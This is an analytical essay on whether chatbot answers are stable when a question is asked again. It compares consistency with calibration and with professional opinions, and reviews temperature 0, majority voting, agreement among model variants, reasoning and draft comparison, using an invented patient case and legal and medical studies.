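Some professionals already grade their opinions. An American tax adviser who gives a formal opinion usually states how strong the client's position is, using a fixed scale. Wood LLP's *Why Tax Opinions Are Valuable* offers a law firm's rule of thumb for what the grades mean:

| Grade | Chance that the position succeeds |
|---|---|
| Not frivolous | 10% to 20% |
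| Reasonable basis | About one in three |
| Substantial authority | About 40% |
| More likely than not | Over 50% |
| Should | About 60% |
| Will | Nearly certain |

These percentages are mostly set by custom. However, the Code of Federal Regulations (2010) defined "more likely than not" as a likelihood greater than 50%. According to Smith's *Tax opinion confidence levels*, "should" has no direct basis in the tax code or its regulations, while the lower grades correspond to specific protections from penalties.

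An adviser who gives a tax position too generous a grade can expose herself and her client to penalties. The Tax Adviser explains that someone who prepares a tax return generally needs substantial authority for a position to avoid a penalty. A reasonable basis is enough if the return adequately discloses the position, but a position on a tax shelter must be more likely than not to succeed.

The tax scale shows that a professional can commit to an opinion by degrees. "Should" is weaker than "will", but it is still one opinion with a definite strength, and the adviser can defend that strength by citing statutes and cases. Clients regularly act on such opinions. So a chatbot that answered "probably restart" wouldn't fall short of professional standards merely because it hedged.

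But the tax grades measure how likely a position is to be right, while Yona and colleagues' measure how likely the system is to repeat its answer. A lawyer who writes "should" estimates that the position would succeed if the tax authority challenged it. She makes no prediction about whether she would write "should" again another time. If the chatbot expressed its 70% as a tax grade, "restart" would rank above "should", although nobody has shown that restarting is even more likely than not to be right for this woman.

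Two chatbots can each report accurately how often they repeat an answer, even when their answers conflict. One might recommend restarting in 95% of conversations and the other might recommend waiting in 95%. By contrast, two tax lawyers who each gave a "will" opinion on opposite sides of the same question could not both be right, and a court could eventually show which was wrong.

### Mistakes that never change

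A model can also repeat an error every time. If all 20 answers told the woman to restart at double the usual dose, the chatbot would be faithful if it sounded certain. Yona and colleagues accept this and call such errors "honest mistakes", which developers can reduce only by giving models more knowledge. They present faithful uncertainty as a complement to that work, for cases in which the model's answers conflict.

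The phrase "honest mistake" only partly fits a model's errors. A doctor makes an honest mistake when she says what she believes and is wrong. Applying the phrase to a model means treating its tendency to repeat an answer as a substitute for belief, and it is disputed whether that tendency can be one. Even among people, an honest mistake may be negligent. A doctor who prescribes a double dose because she sincerely believes it is correct has still failed her patient, even though she has not lied.

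How well a model's consistency predicts its accuracy depends on the questions. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of very hard expert questions, Gani and colleagues found that two reasoning models repeated their reasoning steps 65% to 70% of the time when resampled, yet only 6% and 11% of their final answers were right. The comparison is rough because steps are not whole answers, but it shows that a model can be fairly consistent while nearly always wrong. For more ordinary factual questions, *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (Ni, Bi and colleagues, 2025) reports that agreement among a model's answers correlated strongly with accuracy, although the answers agreed more often than they were right.

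Because of that correlation, a model's confidence that it would repeat an answer can be converted into confidence that the answer is correct. Ni and colleagues first trained models to predict how often they would repeat an answer, which requires no answer key, and then corrected the predictions using 1,000 questions with known answers. The result came within about 2% of what they achieved with more than 560,000 such questions. This method produces *calibration*, a match between stated confidence and how often the answers are correct, which is much closer to what a tax opinion offers. But the correction depends on an answer key, and none exists for questions like the woman's.

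Yona and colleagues point out that a model can be perfectly calibrated without helping anyone tell its good answers from its bad ones, as when it is right 60% of the time and attaches "60% sure" to every answer. Faithfulness, by contrast, applies to each answer separately. Calibration and faithfulness can also conflict. When Liu and colleagues applied two methods meant to match confidence to correctness in the MetaFaith tests, cMFG scores fell from 0.5–0.6 to 0.1–0.3.

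A single hedge can't be both faithful and well calibrated when the chance that a chatbot would repeat its answer differs from the chance that the answer is right. Suppose a chatbot would repeat its advice on some topic nine times in ten, but is right on that topic only half the time. "I'm 90% sure" would be faithful but would overstate its accuracy, while "I'm 50% sure" would be well calibrated but not faithful. The chatbot could give both numbers where someone has measured both. For the woman's question, only the chance of repeating the answer is available.

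The first number also depends on how the company runs the model. At a low enough temperature, a chatbot whose answers now split 70 to 30 might recommend restarting every time. It could then say "I am certain" and be faithful, though nobody had learned anything new about strokes or bleeds. In the MetaFaith study, Liu and colleagues list the choice of temperature among the matters that need more research. Training has a similar effect. Yona and colleagues cite growing evidence that the later stages of training, which teach a model to follow instructions and behave well, make it more overconfident. A company could therefore make its chatbot's confident tone match its answers by making the answers more uniform, without giving the woman any better information.

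A chatbot can also be asked how sure it is, but its rating may be a better guide to whether it will keep its answer than to whether the answer is correct. Kumaran (2026) tested this in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*. Models answered a question and rated their confidence. In a separate step, they saw their answer again and chose either to pass it on to an imaginary user or to replace it with "I don't know". Kumaran measured how well the rating predicted this choice and how well it predicted correctness, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Across four models that answered without extended reasoning, ratings on a verbal scale predicted the choice better than they predicted correctness, by a median of 0.13. For confidence computed from the probabilities of the answer options, the difference was only about 0.02. The stated ratings of four reasoning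 models also predicted the choice better than they predicted correctness.

Kumaran concludes that a stated rating mainly reflects how ready the model is to commit to an answer. "Commit" here means passing the answer on, which is much weaker than commitment in Marsili's sense because the model doesn't have to defend the answer to anyone. The experiment didn't test whether the ratings predict repetition. But when a model picks an option directly, the probability of that option is closely related to the chance of picking it again, and in this experiment that probability predicted correctness better than the stated rating did. This counts against trusting a chatbot's own description of its confidence unless someone has trained the chatbot on resampled answers and checked its descriptions against them.

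### What readers make of a hedge

The formula defines decisiveness as a reader's estimate of how likely the claim is to be *true*, and intrinsic confidence as how often the model *repeats* it. So an answer with a perfect score leaves the woman believing that restarting is 70% likely to be right for her, when the figure shows only that the chatbot recommends it 70% of the time. Yona and colleagues recognise that their proposal needs users who expect models to express uncertainty and can interpret it. Most patients would have to learn a new meaning for "probably" that differs from their doctor's.

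She also can't learn from a hedge why the chatbot is uncertain. The answers might vary because nobody has said what caused the first bleed, in which case she could get her scan reviewed, or because the two dangers are hard to weigh against each other, in which case she could think about which outcome she fears more. They might also vary because the trials are small, which she can't change. Yona and colleagues agree that a single score isn't enough, and they list finding the source of a model's uncertainty as an open problem.

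Experiments on how people react to hedges give mixed results. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) warns that models' failure to express uncertainty leads people to rely too much on wrong answers. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) reviews earlier studies and reports that expressions of uncertainty can reduce reliance. It also describes an experiment in which people responded largely to whether a model's answers were consistent and less to whether they were correct. If that holds for patients, they might trust "I would tell you the same every time" more than they should, because they could easily take it as evidence that the advice is right.

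The way a system displays uncertainty also affects how people use its answers. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), a large experiment on decisions made with a model's help, compared uncertainty marks on individual words, on relations within an answer, and on the whole answer. Marks on individual words made people agree with the AI more often. Marks on relations made them click fewer links and run fewer searches, apparently because they relied on the marks instead. Marks on the whole answer made people less confident in their own final answers. For the woman, fewer searches would be the worst of these effects, because knowing how likely the system is to repeat its advice is no substitute for checking whether the advice is sound.

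Companies may also resist because users seem to prefer decisive answers. Yona and colleagues reply that their proposal isn't meant for creative work, and that a long answer can flag a doubtful date or line of code without hedging everything else. This helps with minor details, but in the woman's case the doubtful part is the recommendation itself, so the hedge will be noticeable wherever it goes. The human raters in the MetaFaith study did prefer the better-hedged answers, though they were comparing texts, not deciding on a treatment.

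Several of these problems would shrink if the chatbot said outright what its confidence refers to:

> I lean towards restarting, but not firmly. If you asked me again from scratch, I would recommend waiting about three times in ten. That doesn't mean restarting has a 70% chance of being right for you. I could change my advice if a scan showed what caused your first bleed, so I suggest asking your doctor about that before you decide.

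Anyone can test the second sentence by resampling, so it is clear what the company has committed to. If the chatbot recommended waiting six times in ten, the statement would be false, and the company would owe users a correction even if waiting and restarting were both defensible. But the commitment covers only the chatbot's behaviour. If the woman restarts and has another bleed, the statement about repetition may still have been accurate.

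### A judge who asked 30 times

A reader can also look at the variation directly. In *United States v. Deleon* (2024), the Eleventh Circuit, an American federal appeals court, upheld a tougher sentence for a robber, ruling that he had "physically restrained" a cashier by pointing a gun at him. Judge Kevin Newsom agreed that precedent required this result but thought the precedents wrong, and he wrote separately about the phrase's ordinary meaning. *Generative Misinterpretation* (2026) notes that this was the second case in which he had consulted language models about a disputed term.

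Newsom asked Claude the same question twice and got slightly different answers, which worried him because a printed dictionary doesn't change within seconds. So he asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini for the ordinary meaning of "physically restrained" ten times each, in a new conversation each time. He reasoned that wildly different answers would suggest a lack of confidence, and that answers with a "common core" would deserve more trust. The wording and examples varied, but all 30 answers tied the phrase to bodily force or a physical object, so pointing a gun would not be enough under that definition.

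He also argued that some variation makes models more useful for testing ordinary meaning, because the ideal test would be to ask every speaker of American English, and their answers would also differ in minor ways. Individual replies to a survey differ, yet the survey still yields a fact about the population. A post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy therefore goes too far in concluding that when the same question gets different answers over time, the answers are matters of opinion and not empirical facts. But 30 answers from three models are not a survey of 30 speakers, and they may not vary the way usage varies among real people.

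Chandak and colleagues found such a mismatch between models and doctors, so Newsom's comparison with a population of speakers doesn't apply to the woman's question. His other idea does apply, because the split between 14 answers and 6 shows that the chatbot has no settled recommendation, whatever doctors think.

His experiment was also an easy test of consistency. Ten matching answers from one model are still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a disagreement rate of up to about 26%. And he asked for a definition, so his results don't show how the models would have applied it to the robbery. Other federal appeals courts had disagreed about whether holding someone at gunpoint counts as physical restraint. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme got contradictory answers from the same model on questions that had divided judges in this way.

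The woman could do what Newsom did, though few patients would think of it. If she sent her message in ten new conversations, she would have a 97% chance of seeing both recommendations at least once.

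## The view that the system should settle on one answer before it speaks

The company could run the woman's message many times before showing her an answer. A doctor may lean in the morning towards restarting a patient's blood thinner and after lunch towards waiting, then look at the scan and give the patient one recommendation. Nobody calls the doctor inconsistent for wavering, because she hadn't yet told the patient anything. On this view, the 14 answers and the 6 are also drafts, and engineers should build a system that works through such drafts and then gives one answer, so that patients can expect from it what they expect from a doctor.

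*Small Models Exhibit Limited Answer Consistency in Repetition Trials* (Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues, 2026) makes the practical case for settling on one answer with an imagined AI radiologist. If it gave contradictory readings of the same X-ray, patients and physicians would be very suspicious. Their suspicion makes sense because they expect the X-ray to determine the reading. But a system could repeat a stored answer without having any better grounds for it, so a method for making answers repeatable should also support the other parts of the professional ideal: reasoning, unity and answerability.

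### Fixing the output

The simplest way to get a single answer is to set the temperature to 0, so that the software always picks the most likely token, but this often fails. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme sent 500 hard legal questions to three models at that setting, 20 times each. Claude 3.5 gave conflicting answers to 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o to 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 to 50.4%. Newer models have replaced all three, but one cause of the inconsistency is how companies run models, and a better model doesn't remove that cause.

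*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in 2025 by the AI company Thinking Machines, traces the problem to rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding. If it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ first and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1. A model adds up long lists of numbers to compute the probability of each token. To save time, the server processes several users' requests together, and the number of requests affects the order of the sums. The resulting tiny differences can determine which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks, and that choice affects the rest of the answer. Even at temperature 0, the woman's advice could depend on how many other people were using the chatbot at that moment.

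Thinking Machines asked a large open model 1,000 times at temperature 0 to describe the physicist Richard Feynman, and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". After the engineers rewrote the software to add numbers in the same order whatever the load, all 1,000 responses were identical throughout. In a separate speed test, the ordinary software took 26 seconds to answer 1,000 short requests. The first repeatable version took 55 seconds, about 2.1 times as long, and an improved one took 42, about 1.6 times as long. The engineers had not yet made a serious effort to speed up the repeatable software.

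A company can also leave the temperature unchanged and fix the *seed*, the number from which software generates random draws. The same seed and text should then give the same answer, if the rounding is also the same. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme had also fixed the seed for GPT-4o, and it still gave conflicting answers to 43.0% of the questions.

Even a seed that worked perfectly would only repeat one random draw. About three seeds in ten would produce "wait" for the woman. If the company chose one of them, all 100,000 patients who sent her exact message would be told to wait, and the company could truthfully advertise 100% stability. But the answer would be no more considered than when it appeared in 30% of conversations.

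Temperature 0 seems less arbitrary because it follows the model's probabilities, but it does so one token at a time. Suppose 40% of answers open with the woman's past bleed, and three-quarters of those end in "wait". Another 30% open with her risk of stroke and 30% with the trial, and all of these end in "restart". Overall, 70% of answers recommend restarting. But at temperature 0 the chatbot opens with the bleed every time, because that is the most likely opening, and will probably recommend waiting every time.

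An unchanging answer also doesn't show when, or whether, the model settled the question. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, point out that software that always picks the most likely token must reproduce the same ending, so the repetition isn't evidence of an early decision. They instead measured how probable "yes" and "no" were at each point as a small model worked through simple arithmetic questions. On average, the model's preference became stable 17 to 31 tokens before the answer appeared. It did so on wrong answers too. A model can therefore settle on an answer before stating it, but this doesn't show that it would settle on the same answer in another conversation.

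Patients also rarely type identical messages. Resampling the same message with a fixed seed gives the same answer, but if another patient writes "blood thinner" where the woman wrote "anticoagulant", the probabilities change and the same random numbers may select different words. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026), a study of models that grade other models' work, found that a system can become more stable when the same prompt is repeated but less stable when the prompt is reworded. The company would therefore have to test its system with both repeated and reworded messages.

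### Majority vote

A *majority vote* takes several answers and gives the user only the most common conclusion. Computer scientists also call it self-consistency. With 21 answers and two possible conclusions, "restart" wins if it appears at least 11 times. If each answer independently has a 70% chance of being "restart", the chance that it wins is:

P = Σ C(21, *k*) × 0.7^*k* × 0.3^(21 − *k*), for *k* from 11 to 21, ≈ 0.974

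Here C(21, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* of the 21 answers say "restart". By the same formula as for single answers, two patients who each get the result of their own vote will receive opposite advice about 5% of the time. The improvement depends heavily on how uneven the split was to begin with:

| Stability of one answer | Pairs who get opposite advice from one answer each | Chance that a vote of 21 gives the leading answer | Pairs who get opposite advice from votes of 21 |
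|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 50% | 68% | 44% |
| 60% | 48% | 83% | 29% |
| 70% | 42% | 97% | 5% |
| 80% | 32% | 99.9% | 0.2% |

If the company had promised that at most 5% of pairs would get opposite advice, a vote of 21 answers would just miss the target at 70% stability, and a vote of 23 would meet it. At 55%, a vote would need about 370 answers to do as well as 21 answers do at 70%. The company can't be sure which row applies to the woman, because her 20 answers are consistent with every row. Voting works worst on the closest questions, where patients most need the system to settle on one answer.

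The calculation also assumes that the probabilities stay the same from one vote to the next. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, compared pairs of 50-answer votes by GPT-4.1 mini, with the two votes in each pair taken from different batches of data. The two votes had different winners on 40% of a set of hard science questions with four options, and on 82% of a set of competition mathematics problems with open answers. Chance explains only part of this. On the science questions, when at least 98% of one vote's answers agreed, the other vote still had a different winner 17% of the time. That would almost never happen if both batches had drawn from the same probabilities, so the probabilities had probably changed, and taking more answers doesn't protect against that.

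Voting also magnifies whatever the model already tends to do. If the model took a vote of 21 answers for each of 100,000 patients like the woman, it would tell about 97,400 to restart and 2,600 to wait. If restarting is right for all of them, voting cuts wrong answers from 30,000 to 2,600, but if waiting is right, it raises them from 70,000 to 97,400. Zhang, Tang and colleagues found this effect on the hardest science questions. Where a smaller model, GPT-4.1 nano, was right only about 13% of the time, voting lowered its accuracy by 9 percentage points.

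Voting barely changes accuracy on some tasks. In *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026), voting among three answers to questions about legal documents changed the accuracy of four recent models by about one percentage point at most. One of them, Gemini 3.5 Flash, gave the same answer all 12 times to every question in one test, so voting could not have changed its answers there. Three identical calls to another model cost $0.0086 per decision. At that rate, 21 calls would cost about 6 cents, which is little for a serious medical question but a lot for a service that answers millions of casual ones.

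Research on people gives some reason to pool answers from a single source. In 2008 the psychologists Edward Vul and Harold Pashler asked people to guess the numerical answers to factual questions, then to guess again. The average of someone's two guesses tended to be closer to the truth than either guess alone, especially if three weeks had passed between them. Even then, a second guess from the same person helped only about a third as much as a guess from somebody else, presumably because people repeat many of their own errors.

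A model's repeated answers share errors too, and pooling the answers can't remove them. The comparison also works better for numbers than for recommendations, because a guess that is too high can offset one that is too low, but there is no average of "restart" and "wait". The company could sensibly average 21 estimates of the woman's stroke risk, but when it counts recommendations instead, it discards the minority.

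A vote gives the woman one answer, but the system chooses it by counting. The text she reads would probably come from one of the winning answers, so it would explain why a stroke is the greater danger. The system, however, would not have weighed that argument against the arguments for waiting. Unless the company reports the split, she also can't tell an 11–10 vote from a unanimous one.

### Answering only when variants of the model agree

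A panel of doctors might recommend a course only if all its members favoured it, and otherwise describe the courses still under consideration. Manchingal, Nikolenko and Cuzzolin (2026), in *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty*, built a system that works in a similar way. They trained five small add-ons for a model, called *adapters*, on the same kind of data. The adapters differed in details such as size, which parts of the model they changed, how fast they learned and which examples they were trained on. Each adapter produces a slightly different version of the model, and nothing in the data shows which version is best.

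The system calculates how likely each of the five versions is to give each answer. An answer's lower probability is the smallest of its five numbers, and its upper probability is the largest. The system commits to an answer only if that answer's lower probability is higher than the upper probability of every alternative. If no answer meets this test, the system returns all the answers it can't rule out. The name "credal" comes from *credal set*, a set of probability distributions that someone treats as plausible instead of choosing one.

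Suppose the five versions give "restart" probabilities of 0.62, 0.66, 0.70, 0.74 and 0.78. The lower probability of "restart" is 0.62 and the upper probability of "wait" is 0.38, so the system commits to "restart". If the first version instead gave "restart" only 0.45, "wait" would have an upper probability of 0.55, and the system would return both answers. With two options, the system commits to one only if every version gives that same one a probability above 0.5.

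This kind of agreement is different from stability. The first system would tell every patient to restart, even though each version of the model on its own would recommend waiting in 22% to 38% of conversations. The rule checks whether a slightly different training run would have reversed the model's preference. That makes the answer less arbitrary than one chosen by a seed, because the system doesn't commit when the preference depends on the details of the training run.

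Manchingal and colleagues tested the method on three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. On multiple-choice science questions, the system committed to an answer 73% to 91% of the time, and 89% to 98% of those answers were right. On questions about a passage, which it had to answer in its own words, it committed only 31% to 48% of the time. Of those answers, 91% to 96% were right, compared with 74% to 78% if it had answered every question. When the researchers replaced the passage with a wrong one, it committed no more than 8% of the time.

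The system can also hold back for trivial reasons. On one set of trivia questions with a supporting passage, it committed to an answer on only 1% to 6% of them, largely because the adapters formatted their answers differently. The method is also slow. On two of the test sets, it took roughly 12 to 24 seconds per question to find the candidate answers and check which meant the same thing, while a common alternative that samples 16 answers took 2 to 3 seconds.

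In medicine a wrong answer may do far more harm than a right one does good. For such cases Manchingal and colleagues derive a stricter rule, under which the system should commit only when the lower probability is at least κ/(1 + κ), where κ is the ratio of that harm to that good. With κ = 4 the threshold is 0.8, so the 0.62 in the example would not be enough. But the rule treats the probability that a model gives an answer as the probability that the answer is right, and nobody can check that assumption for the woman's question.

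Manchingal and colleagues warn that users may mistake a committed answer for a correct one. All five versions share the same underlying model, so they can all make the same mistake, and no rule based on their agreement can detect it.

### Unanimous and wrong

Shared mistakes are common enough to matter in medicine. Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Unanimously Wrong*, had a small model, Qwen3-8B, answer questions from a medical licensing exam eight times each. All eight answers agreed on 746 questions and were wrong on 100 of those (13.4%). On a much harder set of expert questions, 79.0% of the unanimous answers were wrong.

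Larger models also repeat their errors. Pinhanez and colleagues asked Llama 3.3, a 70-billion-parameter model, general-knowledge questions ten times each. It gave the same answer at least nine times on 94% to 98% of them, depending on the temperature, and that repeated answer was wrong on 16% to 18% of all the questions. In *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (2026), a system called Luna Decisions chose the same option in all three runs on every one of the 1,271 medical questions it completed. Its accuracy was 89.08%, so it made the same mistakes in every run.

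Pinhanez and colleagues' results also count against lowering the temperature to get agreement. At a temperature of 0.3, a small Llama model gave consistent answers to 53% of the questions, and 81% of those answers were right. At 1.0 it was consistent on only 11%, but 94% of those were right. Agreement is better evidence that an answer is right at a high temperature, where the output is more random, than at a low one. A company that sets its chatbot's temperature to 0 therefore loses information about which answers deserve trust.

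To break up false agreement, Wang and colleagues built a system that searched medical texts for evidence against each unanimous answer, then showed the model that evidence and had it answer eight more times. The model changed 14.0% to 26.5% of its wrong answers and 3.3% to 5.5% of its right ones. A change was therefore evidence of error, although most wrong answers stayed the same. When the system also checked whether the eight explanations supported one another, it could answer more than half of the unanimous exam questions with an error rate of 9.0% and leave the rest to a clinician.

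This comes closer to professional judgment than counting does, because an answer has to withstand an objection before the patient sees it. But Wang and colleagues could measure the benefit only because the exam had an answer key. If the model kept recommending "restart" to the woman after reading about the extra brain bleeds in the trial, its recommendation would be firm but could still be bad advice.

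### Longer reasoning

Many models can write a longer chain of thought before answering, and some evidence suggests that this makes their conclusions more stable. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) compared six sizes of the Qwen 3 model with and without long reasoning. Reasoning improved accuracy and consistency, though the models still often changed their answers when the researchers reworded a question. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme also tested o1, an early OpenAI reasoning model, on 50 of their legal questions. It contradicted itself on 28%, fewer than GPT-4o did overall, even though OpenAI had fixed o1's temperature at 1.

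Other studies found no gain in consistency. *Paraphrase Brittleness in Production Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Recommendation* (2026) measured, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much a model's lists of recommended products overlapped when it answered the same request again. Raising the reasoning effort from low to high moved the overlap from 0.50 to 0.54 for one model and from 0.61 to 0.59 for another. The study attributes about 0.005 of the rise and about 0.015 of the fall to effort. In *Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs* (2026), models with reasoning switched on took 2.6 to 4.6 times as long to answer questions about places, and their answers were no more consistent.

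More stability isn't always an improvement either. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) describes a test in which models took a graduate economics exam five times, with and without a misleading passage. The passage lowered accuracy by about the same amount for all types of model. After reading it, models with no reasoning mode repeated the same final answer slightly more often, while models that reason by default did so slightly less often. A company choosing between them on stability alone would have preferred the models that had settled on the wrong answer.

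A model's answers may also vary because the case is hard. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) tested models on moral dilemmas, putting the question in different ways. Reasoning models were no more stable than others, and their judgments were least stable on the dilemmas where they most visibly checked assumptions and counterarguments. The study attributes this mainly to the ambiguity of those dilemmas. A doctor would probably also think longest about ambiguous cases, but she would finish with one view.

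### Comparing the drafts

A system could reach one view by drafting several answers and then reading them in a final step, which would compare the case for restarting with the case for waiting and give reasons for preferring one. None of the 20 answers does this on its own. The drafts would play the same role as a doctor's first reading of the trials.

Farmanfarmaian (2026), in *Selection, Recombination, or a Fresh Solve?*, tested how much such a step adds, using a small model and 60 competition mathematics problems. The model read four drafts and then wrote a final solution. Farmanfarmaian compared its accuracy with a fresh attempt that saw no drafts, and with a vote among the four:

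| Correct drafts out of four | Final step that reads the drafts | Fresh attempt | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.5% | 27.7% | 0% |
| One | 67.2% | 43.0% | 15.6% |
| Two or more | 88.7% | 59.7% | 96.0% |

When only one draft was correct, the final step found the right answer about two-thirds of the time, while the vote usually chose a wrong one. Comparing drafts can therefore pick out a good argument even when most drafts disagree with it, although there were too few problems to establish that this beats a fresh attempt. When every draft was wrong, reading them did more harm than good. In those cases, 84% to 90% of the final step's wrong answers repeated one from the drafts, a far higher share than in the fresh attempts. Solutions to unrelated problems also lowered accuracy, so copying may not fully explain the harm.

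*The Majority is not always right* (2025) proposes training a model to combine drafts, so that it can recover correct answers that a majority vote would discard. Mathematics suits this training because the trainers can check the final answer. They would have no comparable way to reward a model for correctly weighing the risk of a stroke against the risk of a bleed.

In the woman's case, the final step needs drafts that cover both restarting and waiting. If the system writes four drafts, there is a 24% chance (0.7⁴) that it answers "restart" in all of them, leaving no case for waiting to consider. With ten drafts, the chance falls to about 3%. Engineers could avoid the problem by always asking for the best case for each course, as a careful lawyer does before adopting a draft.

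Even then, the system produces the comparison by the same random process as the drafts. If the final step favours restarting in 70% of runs, the woman's advice is as unstable as before, and the system has used several times as much computing. Farmanfarmaian measured accuracy and didn't test whether repeating the procedure would give the same answer. *Collective AI can amplify tiny perturbations into divergent decisions* (2026) gives a reason to test this, because discussion can magnify a small early difference instead of correcting it. Committees of five models exchanged arguments over several rounds and still reached different decisions in nominally identical runs at temperature 0.

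The company would therefore have to repeat the entire procedure many times, including both the drafting and the comparison. If the system chose "restart" in 98 of 100 runs, and changed its answer when the woman added that her scan showed a kind of bleed that tends to recur, its answer would have much of what people expect from a considered opinion. If the runs still split 70 to 30, the system could say that it had no settled recommendation, as an expert witness who cannot reach a definite opinion must do.

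### What each method leaves out

| Method | Reasoning | One answer? | Repeatable? | Extra computing | Disagreement the patient doesn't see |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0 or a fixed seed | No more than in any single answer | Yes | For the exact same text, if the software also controls rounding | 1.6 to 2.1 times the running time in Thinking Machines' test | All of it |
| Vote of 21 | In each answer, but not in the choice between them | Yes | 95% of pairs agree at 70% stability, 56% at 55% | 21 answers instead of one | Every losing answer |
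| Agreement among five variants | A check on training choices, with no added reasons | Only if the variants agree | Largely, because it calculates probabilities without random draws | Five versions of the model, and a search for candidate answers | The doubts within each variant when the system commits |
| Comparing drafts | Reasons for preferring one course to the other | Yes, if the comparison reaches a conclusion | Unknown until someone resamples the whole procedure | Several drafts and a final step | The losing drafts, unless the final answer describes them |

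None of these methods makes anyone answerable for the advice. A doctor or a company still has to accept that role. But the method affects what they could tell the woman if she phoned to ask why she should restart rather than wait. With a fixed seed, they could honestly say only that the software used a particular number. After a vote, they could say that most of the answers were to restart. If the company had saved the comparison of the draft answers, it could give her the reasons for preferring one course, and she or her doctor could dispute them.

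## How often models and professionals change their own advice

The split of 14 answers to 6 is invented, but real models from 2024 and early 2025 sometimes varied that much, including on a case close to this woman's. Models released since then usually repeat their recommendation, even on questions that divide doctors, though their answers still vary on a minority of cases. Human experts also contradict themselves when they unknowingly review the same case twice. Researchers have used such different tests that a model can look erratic in one study and perfectly consistent in another.

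### Legal questions that divided judges

Blair-Stanek and Van Durme built their 500 questions from decisions of the American federal appeals courts, which usually hear cases in panels of three judges. They chose only cases in which one judge had dissented. They had OpenAI's o1 condense each case into three paragraphs of facts and one paragraph of argument for each side. They told it to make the two arguments equally strong and to change the names, because the original opinions were almost certainly in models' training data.

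The share of questions with conflicting answers ranged from 10.6% for Claude 3.5 to 50.4% for Gemini 1.5. This was a strict test, because one differing answer out of 20 counted as a conflict. Two lawyers who each asked Gemini 1.5 the same question once would have got opposite answers at most about a quarter of the time, even if every unstable question had split 10 to 10. The true figure was probably well below that, because many of the unstable questions for GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 had stability just under 100%.

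The questions were also unusually evenly balanced. GPT-4o picked the party that had won in court only 54% of the time, Claude 3.5 53%, and Gemini 1.5 46%. The summaries made both sides' arguments equally strong, which may have removed whatever decided the real cases. So the results probably overstate how often these models would have given different answers to a typical client's question.

The closest tests of newer models use different questions. In *Jagged Judges* (2026), models gave verdicts on pairs of opposing arguments. The researchers repeated each item ten times at temperature 0, and ten more times with a random string added to the text. For frontier models, 2% to 9% of the repeated verdicts differed from the original.

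*Same Scores, Different Decisions* reports on 30 questions about contracts. Each model answered every question 12 times, three times for each of four versions of the request. A small recent model, Qwen-3.5-9B, gave the same answers each time it saw the same version, but its answers to 10 of the 30 questions changed between versions. Its accuracy ranged from 67% to 83% depending on the version. One of the larger recent models gave the same answer all 12 times on 25 questions, and 4 of those answers were wrong.

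Legal answers vary less when the documents largely settle the question. In *Generative Gap Filling*, Arbel and Hoffman (2026) hid a term that the parties to a real contract had negotiated, then asked people and models to predict it from the rest of the contract. Practising lawyers were right 59% of the time and models 88%, and the models kept giving the same answer even when their training and prompts differed. The models' accuracy fell to about 60% when the parties had agreed to an unusual term. An article in the National Law Review likewise reports that models answered legal queries far more consistently on simple tasks than on complex ones. A client who asks what notice period her lease requires should therefore see less variation than one who asks whether a court would enforce it.

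### A patient much like this one

Doctors at the University of Pennsylvania tested a case close to the woman's. In *Variation in Large Language Model Recommendations in Challenging Inpatient Management Scenarios* (*Journal of General Internal Medicine*, 2025), Landon, Savage and colleagues gave six models four hospital cases in March and April 2025. They chose decisions on which doctors are known to differ. They asked about each case five times in new sessions, using the models' public websites with the default settings.

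In one case, a 72-year-old woman with atrial fibrillation had bled from a stomach or duodenal ulcer while taking an anticoagulant. Doctors had sealed the bleeding vessel, and two days later she felt better and wanted to go home. The question was whether to restart the drug before she left.

| Model | Usual recommendation | Answers that agreed, out of five |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Restart | 4 |
| o1 | Wait | 3 |
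| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Wait | 5 |
| Grok 3 | Wait | 3 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Restart | 4 |
| OpenEvidence | Restart | 5 |

If we pair each model's five answers in every possible way, a third of the pairs conflict, not far below the 42% in the invented case. Across all four cases, a model's answers all agreed in half of the 24 combinations of model and case, and a quarter of all pairs conflicted.

Landon and colleagues report that consistency fell "as low as 0.60". That is the lowest possible score with five answers and two options, because one option must get at least three of the five. A 3–2 split could therefore come from a model that picks either option with equal probability. Five matching answers are also weak evidence of consistency, since a model that picks its favoured option only 55% of the time will still pick it five times in a row about once in 20 attempts.

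The researchers counted "I would lean toward" and "I would definitely" as the same recommendation, so some of the reversals were between two weak leanings. They kept the cases short, as a busy doctor might type them, and suggest that fuller information might have reduced the variation. OpenEvidence, a system trained on medical literature, gave the same recommendation every time in each of the four cases. But in the ulcer case it was the only system that didn't discuss the patient's risk of stroke, so its consistency did not come from weighing the dangers more fully.

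### Real patient records

*A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (Normand, Borsi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model's advice changes when it reviews the same patient repeatedly, using the records of real patients in north-west England. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b looked for problems with each patient's medicines and proposed what to do about them. An experienced clinician assessed its reviews of 277 patients, and the researchers ran the model ten times per patient.

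When the model found a problem in its first review of a patient's medicines, it found one again 96.4% of the time. When it found none, it reported a problem in the next review 37.1% of the time, even though the patient's record had not changed.

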